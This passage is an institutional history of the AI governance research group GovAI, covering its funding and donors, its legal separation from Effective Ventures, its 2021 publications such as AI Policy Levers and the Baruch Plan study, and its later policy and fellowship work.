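The advisory board was a weak safeguard at this stage. GovAI promised to follow the board's recommendations, but they were not binding. Legal authority lay with the trustees of Effective Ventures, who could overrule GovAI's director but were also responsible for many other projects. McCauley was one of these trustees until March 2024, while also advising GovAI.

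GovAI's later work counts against the simplest form of the objection, since Dafoe's job clearly didn't keep GovAI away from regulation. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and 23 co-authors considered licences for the most capable AI models and enforcement powers for regulators, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). Dafoe was still GovAI's president, and by then a director at Google DeepMind. It is harder to say whether his job influenced the kind of regulation GovAI proposed, because a company as large as Google can afford to comply with a licensing scheme more easily than a small competitor can.

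### The anonymous donor

When GovAI published its report for 2021, Ofer asked another question, this time about the donor who had given through Effective Giving. The first version of the report named the donor, but Ofer could find little information about it. GovAI replied that the donor preferred to remain anonymous, which was not stated in the original grant letter, and removed the name. GovAI confirmed only that the donor was a nonprofit with funding from outside the AI industry. Ofer then deleted the name from the question too.

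If that description is accurate, the gift complied with GovAI's rule on company money. But readers can't verify it or check whether the donor had other interests in AI policy. GovAI again listed a large gift from an anonymous donor in 2023.

### Legal independence

GovAI had always called its fiscal sponsorship temporary, but its sponsor, Effective Ventures, decided to end the arrangement for all its projects. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the FTX Foundation, one of Effective Ventures' major donors. The next month the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the charity. The Commission eventually found that the trustees had acted diligently and met their legal duties. The charity agreed to pay about £3.3 million to settle claims over FTX money.

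In November 2023 Effective Ventures' trustees decided to turn every sponsored project into an independent organisation because they thought this would best serve the charity's purposes. In their *Trustees' Report* (2025) for the following year, they expected the charity itself to wind down in 2026 or later.

GovAI began separating from Effective Ventures in 2024, hoping that independence would make it easier to build an international presence and work more closely with partners. It had to hire people to take over the administration that Effective Ventures had been doing, which made it responsible for some of the overhead it had wanted to escape at Oxford. The separation was complete on 15 November 2024, more than three years after the announcement that GovAI was becoming an independent nonprofit.

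According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024*, the main organisation is now an American 501(c)(3), which controls a British nonprofit company. The advisory board became a board of directors with formal authority. Dafoe, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Cotra, who worked for GovAI's largest funder, left the board. GovAI thanked them and did not connect their departure to conflicts of interest. The board then invited Ding, by then a professor at George Washington University, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI administrator, to join.

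GovAI's money still came from much the same funders. In early 2024 it expected a new commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its expenses for two years, and it said it wanted a wider range of donors. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation. The report again lists Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, among the funders, along with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many smaller donors. It lists Ding, McCauley, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ord and Toner as the board. Dafoe, whose move to DeepMind prompted the departure from Oxford, is no longer a member.

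## The report for 2021 and what became of its plans

GovAI posted its report for 2021 on 5 January 2022, about two months after the relaunch. The report opens with a letter from Garfinkel about the move and GovAI's plans. The rest is mostly a list of finished work, as in the 2020 report.

The list has 24 main publications under seven headings. Political science and international relations has seven, law and policy six, and the economics of AI four. Survey work, cooperative AI and computer science have two each, and history has one. Two of the 24 had already appeared in the 2020 report: Ding and Dafoe's paper on strategic assets and the article about impact statements at NeurIPS.

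Korinek led GovAI's work on economics and co-wrote all four of the report's economics papers. In one of them, he and Joseph Stiglitz argued for steering new technology towards uses that give human workers a larger role. In another new paper, Ding and Dafoe argued that general purpose technologies such as electricity change military power broadly but slowly, partly by making the rest of the economy more productive. Carolyn Ashurst and three co-authors collected all the impact statements from NeurIPS 2020 so that others could check what researchers had written. Only one title in the report mentions large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and it is in the separate list of work by affiliates.

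Three of the new studies show the range of GovAI's methods. All three carry the Oxford address.

### Powers the American government already had

In *AI Policy Levers* (2021), Fischer, Leung and colleagues examined how the US government might use its existing powers to influence AI for national security reasons. They drew up a list of powers from their earlier research, asked experts for additions, and then judged how likely the government was to use each one. They left out diplomacy, tax incentives and anything that would need a new law. They acknowledged that the list was incomplete and their judgements somewhat subjective.

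| Power | What it allows | Verdict in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Paying for AI projects | In use, more likely |
| Foreign investment restrictions | Blocking foreign stakes in US companies | In use, more likely |
| Export controls | Stopping sales of technology abroad | In use, more likely |
| Visa vetting | Refusing some foreign students and workers | In limited use, more plausible |
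| Wider visa routes | Admitting more skilled workers | Major reform unlikely |
| Secrecy orders | Keeping patent applications secret | Extensive use highly unlikely without a security crisis |
| Prepublication screening | Checking papers that researchers submit voluntarily | Unlikely unless security concerns rise a lot |
| Defense Production Act | Requiring companies to supply goods and services for national defence | Unlikely unless security concerns rise a lot |
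| Antitrust enforcement | Breaking up or restraining dominant companies | Unlikely for security reasons |
| "Born secret" doctrine | Classifying a whole field of knowledge in advance | Very unlikely unless security concerns rise a lot |

Several of these powers are poorly suited to AI. A secrecy order applies only to a patent application, and AI researchers usually put their results online almost immediately. The "born secret" doctrine, from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, classifies information about making nuclear weapons from the start. Fischer and colleagues expected that a similar rule for AI would anger researchers, and noted that many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional.

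The verdict on export controls held up well, since the United States sharply restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The use of the Defense Production Act was harder to predict. Fischer and colleagues found it difficult to imagine how the government would apply the Act to AI, and suggested it might put its own orders for special chips first. In October 2023 President Biden instead used the Act to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. But security concerns had risen a good deal by then, which was the condition the verdict had set.

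Fischer and colleagues wrote mainly for other researchers. Their report describes the government's powers and their drawbacks but makes no policy recommendations.

### What machine learning researchers thought

GovAI's 2020 list had included a survey of the American public. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers similar questions. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. They offered one in every ten respondents a $250 gift card, and 524 people, or 17 percent, completed at least part of the survey.

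Of these, 68 percent wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. The figure was 47 percent in a similar 2016 survey, but that survey defined safety differently, so some of the rise may come from the wording. Fifty-nine percent agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it. While 84 percent said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22 percent said the same of the trained model.

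Fifty-eight percent of respondents strongly opposed other researchers' military work on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 percent for surveillance tools and 6 percent for logistics. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to if their own organisation decided to build such weapons. They might not have followed through, but there was some precedent for employee protest. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, the company's image-analysis work for the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

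Researchers and the public also trusted different institutions. On a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), researchers working in the United States rated the US military 0.73, while the American public rated it 1.56. The United Nations got 1.74 from researchers and 1.06 from the public. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the bodies researchers trusted most, such as scientific associations, had little part in running AI.

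These results are relevant to two of the powers that Fischer and colleagues assessed. The government can recruit experts from industry into a reserve for national emergencies under the Defense Production Act, but it can't force them to join, and distrust of the military would probably keep many away. The support for review before publication may not extend to government screening, because the question was about discussions within research institutions. Fischer and colleagues expected very few researchers to send their drafts to a government body.

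The people who answered were more likely to work at universities than those who didn't answer, and their work was cited less. The answers are also from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

### The Baruch Plan

The only entry under history concerns the failed attempt to put nuclear technology under international control, which Dafoe had already used to support his theory of impact. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the attempt from 1944 to 1951, mainly through published histories. They were wary of drawing conclusions from the failure itself, because one large shock could have changed the outcome, so they looked at how people formed beliefs and made decisions.

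In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt about a nuclear arms race, before anyone had tested a bomb. Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy in December 1945. The following March, an American committee advised by a group under J. Robert Oppenheimer finished its plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the commission, made important changes to the plan and presented it in June 1946. Under his version, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union responded within days with a rival plan to ban the weapons first, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

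Zaidi and Dafoe drew nine lessons. The most hopeful is that a frightening enough technology can turn a proposal that would normally seem naive into official policy. Even people who thought mainly in terms of national power supported international control, and their support may have been necessary. But some of the support was cynical or short-lived. By mid-1946, about when Baruch presented his plan, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control. Other lessons concern secrecy, the influence of a badly informed public, and scientists who could shape a proposal but left themselves open to charges of political naivety. Policymakers mostly muddled through, with poor information and short-term aims.

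Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail. The two sides had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945.

The comparison with AI is loose, and most of the differences Zaidi and Dafoe listed make AI harder to control. Private companies develop it, it is already in use throughout the economy, and rivals would find it harder to check on one another. A state with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack gains little from having more, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. AI has also had no event that demonstrated its danger as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. However, Zaidi and Dafoe thought the great powers of 2021 understood one another better than the Americans and Soviets had. Their evidence about the Soviet side is thin, as they acknowledged, so the study is a better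 guide to how the United States might behave than to how its rival would.

### How far GovAI had moved towards policy

GovAI had begun to do more policy research before it left Oxford. Replying to Ofer under the 2021 announcement, Anderljung wrote that most of the group's work so far had been fairly foundational, but that research with fairly concrete advice for policymakers had been increasing for the past one to two years, which puts the start of the change in 2019 or 2020. He gave three reasons, none of which depended on leaving the university: the growing maturity of the field, governments' increasing interest in regulating AI, and the wishes of some people at GovAI.

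The change was still modest in 2021. Two of the six publications under law and policy are about impact statements at a single conference, and *AI Policy Levers* makes no recommendations. The most direct advice to a government was probably a chapter on AI in *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, to which Anderljung and Jade Leung contributed. The 2021 report lists no response to a government consultation, whereas the 2020 report listed one.

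Garfinkel wrote that leaving Oxford had made it easier to hire staff, raise money and develop programmes, and that GovAI therefore planned to explore more field-building and policy work.

### The plans for 2022

Garfinkel's letter and the October 2021 relaunch post set out more plans than the 2020 report had. GovAI described much of what it planned as an experiment that would take about two years, and said it might stop anything that didn't seem worth doing.

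GovAI promised a first Governance of AI Conference for autumn 2022 and hoped to make it an annual event for the field. Its reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025 don't mention such a series. The nearest thing is a November 2024 conference that GovAI organised with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. About 100 people attended, and the organisers had accepted 51 papers. But it was about the safety commitments AI companies had made that year, a much narrower subject than AI governance.

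Neither the student research prizes nor grantmaking, which GovAI had mentioned only as a possibility, appears in those three reports. GovAI had also considered scholarships. It created one-year visiting posts called Research Scholars and supported 15 scholars in 2025, but these posts are closer to jobs than to grants for study.

GovAI planned to hire a chief of staff to take over many of Garfinkel's duties, and it had one by the summer of 2023, when the job also temporarily included running operations. The reports for 2024 and 2025 list Georg Arndt, a former project manager at FHI, as chief of staff.

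The fellowship grew most. It took 12 fellows in 2022 and 24 in 2023, according to GovAI's report for 2023. Fellows spend three months on a supervised research project and meet people who work in the field. For 2025, GovAI gives the number of fellows as 81 in the chapter on training and 74 in Garfinkel's letter. The higher figure fits the 125 percent growth GovAI reported for that year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
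|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $3.9 million | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
| Seasonal fellows | 24 | 36 | 81 (or 74) |
| Applications for the fellowship | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | about 20 | 30 | 40 |

The spending for 2025 includes the one-off cost of fitting out the London office.

GovAI has also started to track what happens to its fellows, which Dafoe had not proposed in 2020. About 60 percent have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. That is encouraging, but GovAI accepted fewer than one in 200 applicants in 2025, and people who pass such a selective process might have found those jobs anyway. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative. In a 2024 survey, former fellows estimated on average that the programme had advanced their careers by a year and increased their future impact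 by 50 percent, though it is hard to see how they could know the second figure.

### The policy team

GovAI carried out its plan for more policy work most clearly through a new team. In August 2022 it announced that Anderljung would lead the team, with Lennart Heim working on computing power and Jonas Schuett on how AI companies govern themselves. The team would also work on regulation. It would try to work out what governments and AI companies should do in the next few years. One method would be to start from a desirable outcome, such as an effective treaty, and reason back to what would have to happen first. The team would spend some time promoting its recommendations but leave most of that to others.

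This differed clearly from *AI Policy Levers*. In 2023 Heim and Janet Egan proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who buy large amounts of computing power. Schuett and colleagues asked experts about 50 possible safety practices for leading AI companies and found wide agreement on many of them.

Governments suddenly wanted this kind of help in 2023, when Britain held the first global summit on AI safety. GovAI wrote memos for British officials, lent staff to the responsible department, and commented on American chip controls. Anderljung later became a vice-chair for drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act. In 2024 GovAI replaced the policy team with several smaller research groups and put Anderljung in charge of both policy and research.

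GovAI can show that people in power read its work and asked for its advice, but it has less evidence that this changed their decisions. Its 2023 report mentions citations in testimony to Congress and says that the US government was exploring checks on cloud customers, though others were also arguing for similar measures.

The careers of GovAI's former staff are better evidence for Dafoe's theory that the people matter more than the papers. Leung, who co-wrote *AI Policy Levers*, had become the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute by November 2025. Heim arrived as a fellow with little experience in the field and left about two years later to lead a research programme at RAND.

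### From a research community to a think tank

In the report for 2021, Garfinkel wrote that GovAI was "building a global research community" to help humanity through the transition to advanced AI. By the 2023 report, the mission was to shape AI's lasting impact by helping important institutions make better decisions. Garfinkel wrote that GovAI had been pursuing this mission since 2016, which is fair as a description of its ultimate aim, because Dafoe had always wanted experts to be ready to advise the powerful. But in 2021 GovAI described the community itself as what it was building. Its website now calls it a think tank that helps "decision-makers in government and industry" through the transition, and it presents training mainly as a way to fill jobs in government, companies and other institutions.

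The topics changed in a similar way. Most of the headings in the 2021 report could be departments of a university. The focus areas on the current website are mostly practical problems:

- threat modelling, which means working out how AI could cause particular harms;
- risk management at AI companies;
- the economics of AI;
- regulation of the most advanced systems;
- geopolitics and military applications;
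- adoption of AI by armed forces and government agencies;
- technical work that supports governance;
- "frontier research" on future capabilities and speculative ideas.

Research on economics and geopolitics has continued since 2021, but much of the new work bears more directly on particular decisions. For instance, Luca Righetti (2025) estimated how much AI could raise the risk of bioterrorism. In his scenario, AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15 to 1 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti's estimate is very uncertain, but a company could use it when deciding how capable a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards.

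History and cooperative AI no longer have their own headings. The question behind the Baruch Plan study still appears under geopolitics, where GovAI asks which forms of international cooperation are viable. GovAI does not list Dafoe's questions about ideal governance under any of the eight areas.
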